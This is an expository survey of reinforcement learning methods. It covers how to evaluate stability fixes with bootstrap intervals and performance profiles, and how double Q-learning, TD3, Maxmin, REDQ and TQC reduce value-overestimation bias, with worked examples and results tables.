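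Even a good measure of failures can miss them if there are too few runs. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59% chance that five seeds will all succeed and a 4% chance that 30 will. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), when all 50 of a method's seeds succeed, the 95% interval for its chance of success starts at 92.9%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

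### Confidence intervals and performance profiles

A bootstrap confidence interval shows how much a summary such as the IQM might change with a different set of runs. This kind of bootstrapping is unrelated to bootstrapping in value learning. The calculation for a benchmark with several tasks goes as follows.

1. For each task separately, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
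2. Calculate the IQM of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Drawing separately for each task, which statisticians call a stratified bootstrap, keeps the mix of tasks constant. In the example with eight runs, treated as a single task, 34% of the samples would not contain the score of 300 and would have a mean of about 39. Another 26% would contain that score at least twice, and their mean would usually exceed 100. The interval for the mean is therefore very wide.

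Bootstrap intervals cannot make up for very few runs. Resampling three scores can give only ten different samples, and none can contain a failure that did not occur in the original runs. On Atari-100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs per game were too narrow, while those from ten were about right. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals as the default, but notes that they generally need more data than Student's t-intervals, which can be used when the distribution of scores suits them.

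A comparison of two algorithms should use a confidence interval for the difference between them, because overlap between their separate intervals does not prove that they perform equally. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, the ACKTR algorithm scored about 44% higher than DDPG on Walker2d, but the interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%, so the data did not show which was better. Studies with many comparisons also need a correction. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good algorithms, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting the intervals or limiting the expected share of false discoveries.

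A performance profile shows the distribution of scores rather than a single summary number. For each threshold $\tau$, it plots the fraction of runs that score above $\tau$, giving every task equal weight. In the example with eight runs, the profile is 7/8 at a threshold of 5, 6/8 at 20, 4/8 at 50 and 1/8 at 100. The early drop to 6/8 reflects the two failures, and the long tail on the right comes from the score of 300. Repeating the bootstrap at each threshold adds a confidence band.

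An algorithm whose curve is above another's everywhere is better at every threshold, but the curves often cross. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison on the full Atari benchmark, IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores above twice human level, but worse at lower thresholds. They also re-examined published results on the DeepMind Control Suite and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of outperforming the earlier method on a randomly chosen task.

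### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 of them in DQN and 25 in Rainbow. To measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning, they first rescale the scores in each environment, so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all the results there and 1 the 95th. The sensitivity is then

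$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h),$$

where $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score with settings $h$ in environment $e$, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. The first term allows different settings in every environment, while the second requires one choice for all of them.

Suppose settings A score 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while settings B score 0.5 and 0.8. Using the best settings for each environment gives an average of 0.85. The best single choice for both environments is B, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

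Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and six variants, each of which rescaled one quantity used in training. They ran each algorithm 200 times on each of five simulated robots with each of 625 combinations of four hyperparameters, more than 4.3 million runs in all. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered hyperparameter sensitivity. The three that rescaled the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average, raised both, and in two of them sensitivity rose more than the score. Part of the apparent improvement from such methods may therefore come from tuning them separately for each environment.

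The measure depends on the environments and the range of settings. It also excludes some of the failures that matter most here, because Adkins and colleagues dropped any combination of settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged over the runs that did not diverge. That is reasonable when comparing tuned performance, but a study of stability would have to count the diverging runs.

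### Fair baselines and test conditions

An unfairly weak baseline, such as the untuned PPO in the comparison with Gradient PPO, can make any fix look good. Giving both algorithms identical settings can also be unfair. In Henderson and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, a large policy network raised DDPG's return from 4,198 to 5,579 but lowered PPO's from 2,201 to −1,180. Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning attempts and the same range of computing time is fairer.

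Tuning also produces its own maximisation bias. If ten settings are equally good and the measured score of each has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of them will look about 0.08 better than it is. Methods with more settings to try gain more from this bias. As a remedy, *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes rerunning the best few settings with new seeds and reporting only the new average. Reporting the highest score reached during training introduces the same kind of bias. CURL appeared to beat DER, another Atari-100k agent, partly because CURL's published score came from a protocol that took a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way, it scored far above CURL.

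Even the choice of code can change an algorithm's measured return. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters on HalfCheetah and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A baseline should therefore at least match the results of its original code.

Atari results also depend on whether the simulator uses sticky actions. With this setting, the simulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the one the agent chose. An agent can no longer succeed by memorising one exact sequence of moves, since the chance that the simulator carries out ten chosen actions in a row is only about 6%. Scores with and without sticky actions are therefore not directly comparable. Agarwal and colleagues note that Rainbow's original results came from a single run per game without sticky actions.

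The choice of benchmark can determine which algorithm performs best. Of the four algorithms that Henderson and colleagues compared, DDPG had the highest average return on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the other three robots. A high return also does not guarantee the intended behaviour. On Swimmer, an agent could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming.

### Examples of recent practice

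Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how they handle these problems. Nagarajan and colleagues used five seeds on each of 57 games and reported the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals. Each run took 2 to 3.5 days on a GPU, which explains why researchers rarely run 50 seeds on a benchmark of this size.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* used 50 seeds, on much smaller problems, and compared its methods on matching seeds. It also averaged returns over the last 20 tests of each run. Its DQN agents' returns still fluctuated so much between these tests that scoring only the final one would have widened the spread between seeds.

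*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) used eight seeds on two simple control tasks. Its confidence intervals cover variation between episodes but not between seeds, and the authors chose the method for their main comparison after seeing the results. The paper discloses these limitations, so readers can give its conclusions less weight.

### What a test of a stability fix should report

A convincing test of a fix has to show that it prevents the failure it targets, that the agent performs at least as well as before, and that the fix itself is responsible for these results.

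- A definition of failure chosen before the runs, such as values above the highest possible return or a final score below a stated level, with the number of failed runs out of the total.
- The measured value error, if the fix is meant to correct values, along with the policy, states and treatment of time limits behind that measurement.
- Every run's final score, including failed runs, with a measure of the worst runs alongside the IQM and an interval over seeds for the difference from the baseline.
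- The tuning budget for each method, and results from new seeds after tuning has ended.
- A comparison with the same agent without the fix, using the same code, amount of data and number of updates, on more than one benchmark.

Studies should report both failures and returns because a fix can improve one and harm the other. In Bu and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, layer normalisation reduced failures but lowered returns in the pairs of runs where neither version failed. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious a failed run is.

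## Separating the choice of an action from its evaluation: double Q-learning

Maximisation bias arises because Q-learning uses the same noisy estimates to pick the best next action and to value it. In double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, the agent keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

### The algorithm

The agent stores its estimates in two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. Each step of learning runs as follows.

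1. The agent chooses an action using both tables. In van Hasselt's experiments it averaged the two values of each action and took the action with the highest average, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It chooses at random which table to update. Suppose it chooses $Q^A$.
4. It finds the action $a^*$ with the highest value in $s'$ according to $Q^A$.
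5. It updates $Q^A$ with the value that $Q^B$ gives to this action:

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\big)$$

If the agent chooses $Q^B$ in step 3, the tables swap roles. Each transition updates only one table, so a lucky reward that raises an action's value in $Q^A$ does not directly raise it in $Q^B$. The tables are not fully independent, because each one's updates use the other's values. Van Hasselt proved that both converge to $Q^*$ under much the same conditions as Q-learning, provided the agent never stops updating either table.

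### Why the estimate can be too low

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the first table estimates their values as $(1, 0)$ and the second as $(0, 1)$. Q-learning with only the first table would use its highest value, 1. Double Q-learning picks the first action because it has the highest value in the first table, but takes that action's value from the second table, which gives the correct value of 0. The correction relies on the tables having different errors. If both contained $(1, 0)$, the double estimate would also be 1.

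When the true values differ, picking the wrong action has a cost. Let the actions be worth 1 and 0, and let every estimate be off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first table then prefers the worse action whenever it underrates the better one and overrates the worse one, which happens a quarter of the time. The second table's estimates are right on average, so the double estimate averages

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 = 0.75,$$

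which is 0.25 too low. The maximum of a single table averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high.

In general, the expected value of the double estimate is $\sum_a P(a^*=a)\,\mu_a$, where $\mu_a$ is the true value of action $a$. This is a weighted average of the true values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, and it is lower whenever an inferior action might be chosen. In the example, the shortfall is a quarter of the action gap for gaps of up to 2. For larger gaps, the errors are too small to change the choice, so there is no shortfall.

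The roulette game suits double Q-learning because nearly all the bets have the same true value, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. Van Hasselt found no significant underestimation there, and the values approached the truth much faster than Q-learning's did. Other problems are less favourable. Cini, D'Eramo and colleagues note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) that no unbiased estimator of the highest mean exists for many kinds of noise, including normally distributed errors. A method can therefore shift or reduce the bias, but it cannot remove it in every case.

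### Double DQN

Training a second deep network would have added cost, so van Hasselt and colleagues used the delayed copy that DQN already had. Double DQN picks the next action with the current weights $\theta$ and values it with the copy's weights $\theta^-$:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

DQN uses $\theta^-$ for both steps. Nothing else in the algorithm changes.

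The delayed copy only partly replaces a second estimator, because it is an earlier version of the same network and shares many of its errors. DQN refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps. In that time the agent replaces only 1% of its million-transition replay buffer, so the two sets of weights have learned from almost the same data. Immediately after each refresh, the weights are identical and the Double DQN target equals the Q-learning target.

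### The Atari experiment

To test whether the new target reduced overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN on six Atari games with six seeds each. Both agents used the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN, and each run lasted 200 million frames. The researchers plotted each agent's average value estimate during training and compared the estimate at the end with the discounted returns of the agent's best policy.

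At the end of training, DQN's value estimates were well above the measured returns, while Double DQN's were much closer. Double DQN also often earned higher returns, so it had learned better policies as well as more accurate values.

In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's value estimates grew so large that van Hasselt and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale. Its scores fell at about the time the estimates began to rise sharply, whereas Double DQN's learning was much more stable. The researchers concluded that overestimation caused the instability, since Double DQN is also an off-policy method with a neural network and would otherwise be unstable too. This is reasonable evidence, but the timing alone cannot show which came first. The earlier study of the deadly triad also found that the Double DQN target makes soft divergence less common, so the experiment does not separate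 the effect of overestimation from that of soft divergence.

They then compared scores on 49 games, again scaled so that random play was 0% and human play was 100%. In the first test, each game began with up to 30 idle moves. In the second, each game began from one of 100 positions taken from a human expert's play, so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves from the usual start.

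| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Tuned Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not reported |
| Usual start, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not reported |
| Human positions, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human positions, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

From the usual start, switching from DQN to Double DQN raised the score on *Road Runner* from 233% to 617% and on *Double Dunk* from 17% to 397%, but lowered it on *Centipede* from 63% to 21%. Double DQN scored lower than DQN on 18 of the 49 games. DQN's scores came from earlier papers, not from runs alongside Double DQN.

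The tuned version refreshed the delayed copy every 30,000 steps instead of 10,000, took fewer random actions, and used one constant for all action values in the last layer. Only the first change was meant to reduce overestimation, and the table does not show how much each change contributed.

### Training two estimators

Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the original idea of training both estimators. Their agent, Deep Double Q-learning (DDQL), has one network with two output layers, called heads. Each head has its own delayed copy, with weights $\theta_1^-$ and $\theta_2^-$. The target for the first head is

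$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_1^-);\, \theta_2^-\big),$$

and the second head's target swaps the two copies. Since both the choice and the valuation use delayed copies, the targets stay fixed between refreshes. Double DQN's targets do not, because its current network can change its choice of action after any update.

The agent updates both heads at once every eight steps, half as often as Double DQN, using a separate batch of 32 transitions for each head. The two heads start with identical weights, and the agent acts on the average of their outputs.

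Nagarajan and colleagues compared DDQL with the tuned version of Double DQN on 57 Atari games, using five seeds and sticky actions. DDQL overestimated less on 42 games. Its interquartile mean was 31% higher, and it did better on 47 games when they averaged scores over all of training. It did clearly worse on some games, such as *H.E.R.O.*, where its average score at the end of training was 18,282, compared with 27,156 for Double DQN.

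Double DQN still overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it earned no reward. This confirms that the delayed copy removes only part of the bias. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested versions that shared fewer layers, to find out how much independence the two estimators need.

| Version of DDQL | Layers that the estimators share | Gain in IQM over Double DQN | Value estimates |
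|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | all but the last | 31% | highest of the three |
| Two branches | only the image-processing layers | 32% | lower, often too low |
| Two networks | none | 23% | lowest, often too low |

Sharing fewer layers made the estimators more independent and lowered their values, but separate networks gave the smallest gain in score. The shared layers may learn more useful features because they serve two tasks at once.

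The other design choices were tested on 11 games. Giving each estimator its own replay buffer, so that no transition trained both, reduced overestimation further, but it slightly lowered the two-head version's score and greatly lowered the score of the version with separate networks. Doubling the update frequency to match Double DQN's also lowered scores, although the values remained less inflated than Double DQN's. Double DQN did not benefit from slower updating in tests with three seeds on all 57 games, so slower updating alone does not explain DDQL's advantage.

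Starting both estimators from the same weights mattered mainly when the networks were separate and their copies were refreshed often. In that setup, different starting weights hurt performance in some games. Choosing the next action with the delayed copy instead of the current network also helped in some games. In *Battle Zone*, the version with separate networks seemed unable to learn without this change.

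### How underestimation can trap the agent

Underestimating a good action's value can make it look no better than its alternatives. Ren, Zhu and colleagues showed in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) that double Q-learning can then settle on the wrong values. In their model, every update computes the correct target from the current values, and imperfect training adds independent noise to each estimate.

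The example has two states and a discount of 0.99. In $s_1$, both actions earn 1 and lead back to $s_1$, so the state is worth 100. In $s_0$, staying earns 1.1 per step and is worth 110 if the agent always stays. Leaving for $s_1$ earns 1 and is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. The noise is uniform between −1 and 1, far too small to hide the difference of 10 between staying and leaving.

But suppose the agent currently values $s_0$ at 100.16. The target for staying is then $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.16 \approx 100.26$, only 0.26 above the target for leaving. With this much noise, the first estimator picks staying just 62% of the time. The new average value of $s_0$ is

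$$0.62 \times 100.26 + 0.38 \times 100 \approx 100.16,$$

so the estimate reproduces itself. Values that do this on average are called fixed points. There is a second one at about 101.16, where the agent picks staying 93% of the time, and a third at the correct value of 110. If the estimate is a little below 101.16, the average update lowers it towards 100.16. If it is a little above, the average update raises it, and it eventually climbs to 110.

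Random errors can free the agent from the trap, but this may take a long time. Ren and colleagues ran a simulation 1,000 times with normally distributed noise and a learning rate of 0.01, starting from a value of 100. After 200,000 iterations, nearly a third of the runs had still not found the optimal solution. They chose the starting value to expose the trap, so this fraction does not indicate how often agents get trapped in practice.

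Ordinary Q-learning does badly under the same noise, so the example is not an argument for going back to it. With two equally good actions in $s_1$, each maximum adds a bias of a third on average, which accumulates and raises that state's value from 100 to about 133. Leaving $s_0$ then looks almost as good as staying, and Q-learning chooses to stay only about 60% of the time. Unlike double Q-learning, it has no fixed point near 110 in this example, so it cannot settle on the correct solution.

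Ren and colleagues' partial remedy puts a floor under the target. From the stored transitions, the agent builds a table of the game, merging only screens that look the same, and computes the best values it can reach using recorded actions. The target is then the larger of two numbers:

$$y = \max\big\{\,y_{\text{double}},\; r + \gamma V_{\text{table}}(s')\,\big\}$$

In the two-state example, a floor of 100.5 for $s_0$ was enough to free the agent, although the true value is 110. But if the table overestimates a state's value, taking the maximum passes that error on, so Ren and colleagues deliberately kept the table's estimates conservative.

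In tests on Atari games, with five runs per game, the method learned faster than Double DQN and reached higher scores in most games. The table did not work well by itself, so the gain came from combining it with the network. These results do not show that Double DQN had been stuck at false fixed points, because the table can also help by carrying rewards back to earlier states more quickly.

### Other ways to balance the bias

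Weighted Q-learning, which D'Eramo and colleagues introduced in 2016, averages over the actions instead of choosing one:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_a w_a\, Q(s',a)$$

The weight $w_a$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ is the best. If two actions have estimates of 1 and 0, and the first has a 70% chance of being better, the next state's value is estimated as 0.7. The bias of this estimate lies between those of the single and double estimators. Cini and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks by running the network many times with dropout and counting how often each action had the highest estimated value.

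*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) instead uses a statistical test to decide which actions to average over. A significance level of 0.5 gives ordinary Q-learning, and lower levels include more actions. In a small textbook problem where noise makes a poor action look attractive, levels of 0.10 or below gave nearly optimal behaviour, but a level of 0.4, which makes only a small correction, did worse than Q-learning after 500 episodes.

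*Self-correcting Q-learning* (2020) corrects overestimation with a single set of estimates. The correction is the difference between an action's latest and previous estimated values, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. It shrinks as the estimates settle, which is why the method converges under the same conditions as Q-learning.

In *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026) removed the maximum from the target. Their agent learns state values separately from its action values. On ten Atari games, it matched or outperformed several alternatives, including Double DQN.

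### Whether lower bias explains the higher scores

The strongest evidence that reducing overestimation helps comes from the original Atari experiment, where changing only the target prevented extreme overestimation and the drop in scores that came with it. The evidence is much weaker for milder overestimation, since DQN overestimated values in all 49 games but still outscored Double DQN on 18 of them.

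Even the result on *Asterix* depends on the training setup. Cini and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Adam optimiser and sticky actions. DQN still overestimated values by a wide margin, but it no longer diverged, and it learned faster and scored higher than Double DQN. Their weighted agent had the least bias and the highest score of the three. Dropout alone did not explain this, since DQN with dropout did worst. The rankings are uncertain because each agent had only three runs, but they suggest that a different training setup can prevent much of the harm from overestimation without removing the bias.

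In the DDQL experiments, separate networks and separate buffers each reduced overestimation but lowered scores relative to the standard version, so reducing bias does not always improve performance. Some of DDQL's 31% gain over Double DQN may come from steadier targets, from features shared by two heads, or from acting on the average of two estimates, which is less noisy than either one. The comparison changes all of these at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to lower bias alone.

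## Taking minima over several critics and adjusting the pessimism

Double Q-learning corrects an overestimation bias that comes from taking a maximum over actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that actor-critic agents such as DDPG also overestimate values. These agents never take that maximum, because the actor supplies the next action, but training the actor to raise the critic's output has much the same effect.

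### How an actor exploits the critic's errors

Suppose an action is a number $a$ between −1 and 1 with a true value of $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0, worth 1. The critic's estimate has an error of $0.5a$, which averages zero over all actions. Training shifts the actor's action to increase the estimate, $1 - a^2 + 0.5a$, until it reaches $a = 0.25$. The estimate there is 1.06, but the true value is 0.94. If the error were $-0.5a$ instead, the actor would end at −0.25 with the same overestimate, because in both cases it moves to where the error is positive.

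Fujimoto and colleagues proved a general version by comparing two small updates to the same actor. One follows the critic's gradient and produces the policy $\pi_{\text{critic}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true values, which a real agent does not know, and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Writing $\hat Q$ for the critic's average estimate and $Q$ for the average true value,

$$\hat Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}).$$

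The first inequality holds because following the critic's gradient is the fastest way to raise the critic's estimate, and the last holds for the same reason, with true values in place of estimates. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underrate $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Together they imply that the critic overrates the updated policy. The excess from one update may be tiny, but bootstrapping carries it into later value estimates, and the actor shifts further toward overrated actions.

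To check this in practice, they trained DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly too high.

Applying Double DQN's remedy, with the delayed critic valuing the current actor's action, left overestimation similar to DDPG's. The actor changes so slowly that the current and delayed networks are nearly the same. Training two actors and two critics, with each critic valuing the other pair's action, reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the two critics' errors are not independent.

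### TD3 and its ablations

Fujimoto and colleagues' agent, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), has one actor and two critics. It trains as follows.

1. For each stored transition, it takes the delayed actor's action in the next state and adds a little random noise $\epsilon$, limited to between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Both delayed critics value this action, and the target uses the lower estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s',\, \pi(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

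3. Both critics train towards this target.
4. After every second critic update, the actor trains to raise the first critic's estimate, and the delayed networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

Using the lower estimate is called clipped double Q-learning. It can make values too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues considered this less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and does not spread their errors. The noise in step 1 smooths each target over nearby actions, which stops the actor from exploiting a narrow peak in the critic's output.

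The delay in step 4 gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor responds to them. An experiment on Hopper supports this. When the actor was fixed, the value estimates converged similarly whether the delayed critic followed the current one slowly or immediately, but when the actor kept learning, they diverged if the delayed networks moved quickly. The divergence therefore came from the actor and critic reacting to each other's errors.

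Removing the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes. The scores below are average returns over ten runs after a million steps. "None of the three" is DDPG with TD3's network sizes and other settings.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without the actor delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
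| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Only the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| None of the three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, nearly all the benefit comes from the minimum. On Hopper, the minimum does little by itself, but removing any of the three changes from the full agent lowers the score by about 900 points or more. On HalfCheetah, the minimum does not help, and adding it alone lowers the score by almost 2,000 points. Most of TD3's advantage over the original DDPG on HalfCheetah comes from the new settings. The study's highest HalfCheetah score, 10,307, came from a version with the Double DQN target, which removed less overestimation than the minimum did. Newer agents that normalise their critics sometimes drop the minimum, as the next section describes.

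### The minimum as a penalty for disagreement

For two numbers, the standard deviation is half the distance between them. If the critics estimate 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so the minimum is $8 - 2 = 6$, the mean minus one standard deviation. It is therefore one setting of a more general target,

$$Q_\beta = \mu_Q - \beta\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the pessimism. Here $\beta = 0$ gives 8, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 7 and $\beta = 1$ gives 6. A value above 1 puts the target below both estimates, and a negative one makes it optimistic.

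Weighted delayed DDPG (WD3), a variant of TD3, uses a weighted average of the minimum and the mean of the critics' estimates. With two critics, the weight on the minimum equals $\beta$, so WD3 covers values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

The penalty is larger where the critics disagree more, so the targets favour states with consistent estimates. This helps only if disagreement is a good sign of error. If both critics estimate 10 for an action worth 6, the minimum is also 10 and the overestimate remains.

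With more than two critics, the minimum becomes more pessimistic. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. The gap grows to 0.85 standard deviations with three critics and 1.54 with ten.

### Averaged-DQN

A larger set of estimates can also reduce noise without adding pessimism. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, kept the last $K$ delayed copies of a DQN and took the maximum of their average:

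$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(s',a';\theta_{i-k})$$

The agent still trains only one network, so it needs the same number of gradient calculations as DQN. It has to run $K$ copies of the network to compute each target, but this part of training takes less computation.

Averaging $K$ separately trained networks would divide the variance of the estimates by $K$ but require $K$ times the training. Anschel and colleagues calculated that, in a simple chain of states, averaging old copies of a single network reduces the variance even more, because each copy has already learned from averaged targets. Their calculation assumes that the errors of successive copies are unrelated, which is doubtful because each network starts from the previous one's weights and learns from almost the same data.

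In seven runs on *Breakout*, DQN's score sometimes dropped suddenly and recovered by the next test, while Averaged-DQN was more stable. Averaging reduces maximisation bias but does not remove it, because the maximum of less noisy estimates is still too high on average.

### Maxmin Q-learning

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, used the number of critics to control the bias. For each action, their agent takes the lowest of $N$ estimates, and then it takes the maximum of these lowest estimates over all actions:

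$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i \le N} Q_i(s',a')$$

With one critic this is Q-learning. Adding critics lowers the target until overestimation turns into underestimation. Lan and colleagues extended Thrun and Schwartz's formula to find where this happens. With $m$ equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$, the average bias is

$$\gamma e\left(1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{k + 1/N}\right).$$

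With eight actions, the bias is $0.78\,\gamma e$ for one critic, $0.40\,\gamma e$ for two, $0.13\,\gamma e$ for three and $-0.06\,\gamma e$ for four. With two actions, two critics make it slightly negative. The right number of critics therefore depends on the number of actions and, in practice, on how much the actions' true values differ.

The method updates one randomly chosen critic per step, so it needs no more gradient calculations than DQN, but each critic gets fewer updates. If the critics split a fixed amount of data, the minimum has a lower variance than a single estimate only when there are at least eight critics, according to Lan and colleagues' formulas. With eight actions, four critics are enough to remove the bias.

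"Maxmin Q-learning: Controlling the Estimation Bias of Q-learning" tested robustness to noise on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The reward is normally −1 per step, and the experiments added random noise to it. In 100 runs per method, Maxmin was about as good as Q-learning, double Q-learning and averaged Q-learning with little noise, and much more stable with a lot. With the most noise, Q-learning and averaged Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

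### REDQ

In Maxmin, the number of critics controls both how much noise the agent averages out and how pessimistic it is. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) separates the two. It trains ten critics on top of SAC but computes the target from the minimum of only two, chosen at random for each update. All ten critics train towards that target, and the actor trains on the average of all ten.

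In the tabular version, Chen and colleagues proved that the expected bias depends on the number of critics in the minimum and not on the size of the ensemble, as long as the critics' errors are independent. Adding critics to the ensemble then makes their average less noisy without making the targets more pessimistic. The number in the minimum can also average a fraction such as 1.5, in which case the agent uses one critic for half the updates and two for the other half.

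REDQ was designed to learn from less data by making 20 updates per environment step, a ratio at which ordinary SAC often fails. It was tested on the four hardest robots in a standard simulated set, with five seeds each, and learned much faster than SAC with one update per step. It was also compared with MBPO, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on data simulated by that model. REDQ's score was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. REDQ had 26% to 70% as many weights as MBPO, depending on the robot, and MBPO took about 75% longer to run.

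To find out why REDQ tolerated so many updates, Chen and colleagues measured both the average bias and how much the bias varied across states and actions. On Ant, the average bias of SAC with 20 updates per step fluctuated, and the bias differed greatly between states. Averaging an ensemble without taking a minimum made the bias more even and improved learning. REDQ's bias was small, negative and nearly the same everywhere for most of training, so it distorted the ranking of actions less. Trends were similar on the other three robots.

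Five critics were enough to make a large difference on Ant. Taking the minimum over more than two critics made the values too low and learning worse. A version of Maxmin became unstable with more than three critics because the negative bias built up quickly. Lan and colleagues had mostly tested Maxmin on games with a few discrete actions, where it worked well with more critics.

REDQ's main drawback is computing time. It updates ten critics 20 times each per environment step, which makes 200 critic updates, compared with two in ordinary SAC. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls REDQ computationally intensive for this reason and explores ways to use a smaller ensemble.

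### Truncated quantile critics

Taking a minimum over whole critics adjusts pessimism only in coarse steps and ignores every estimate but the lowest. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) proposed a finer adjustment in an agent called TQC. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns as 25 numbers, called atoms, that stand for equally likely outcomes. The agent pools the atoms of all its critics, discards the largest few and builds its target from the rest.

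Suppose one critic predicts atoms at 4, 5 and 9, and another predicts atoms at 3, 5 and 6. The average of all six atoms is 5.33, and the lower of the two critics' averages is 4.67. Dropping the largest atom from the pool leaves an average of 4.6, and dropping the two largest leaves 4.25. With five critics of 25 atoms each, discarding two atoms per critic removes 8% of the pool. Pooling before discarding also protects against a single critic whose estimates are far too high, since most of the discarded atoms will come from that critic.

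Over ten seeds per robot, TQC had the highest average return on all five robots. The table gives returns in thousands.

| Robot | TD3 | SAC | TQC | Atoms dropped per critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.31 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.12 | 12.41 | 18.09 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 5.11 | 5.76 | 7.03 | 2 |
| Ant | 5.68 | 6.16 | 8.01 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 5.40 | 7.76 | 9.54 | 2 |

TQC's improvement was statistically significant on every robot except Hopper. But truncation cannot explain the gain on HalfCheetah, where the best setting dropped no atoms. That agrees with the TD3 ablation, in which the minimum was not needed on HalfCheetah. TQC also had more and larger critics than SAC. Tests on Humanoid and Walker2d showed that predicting distributions and using more critics both helped, with little further gain beyond three critics. The number of atoms to drop was chosen separately for each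 robot, which gave TQC an advantage over baselines with fixed settings.

Five critics took 36.8 seconds per 1,000 frames on Humanoid, compared with 10.7 for SAC. Two critics took 17.4 seconds.

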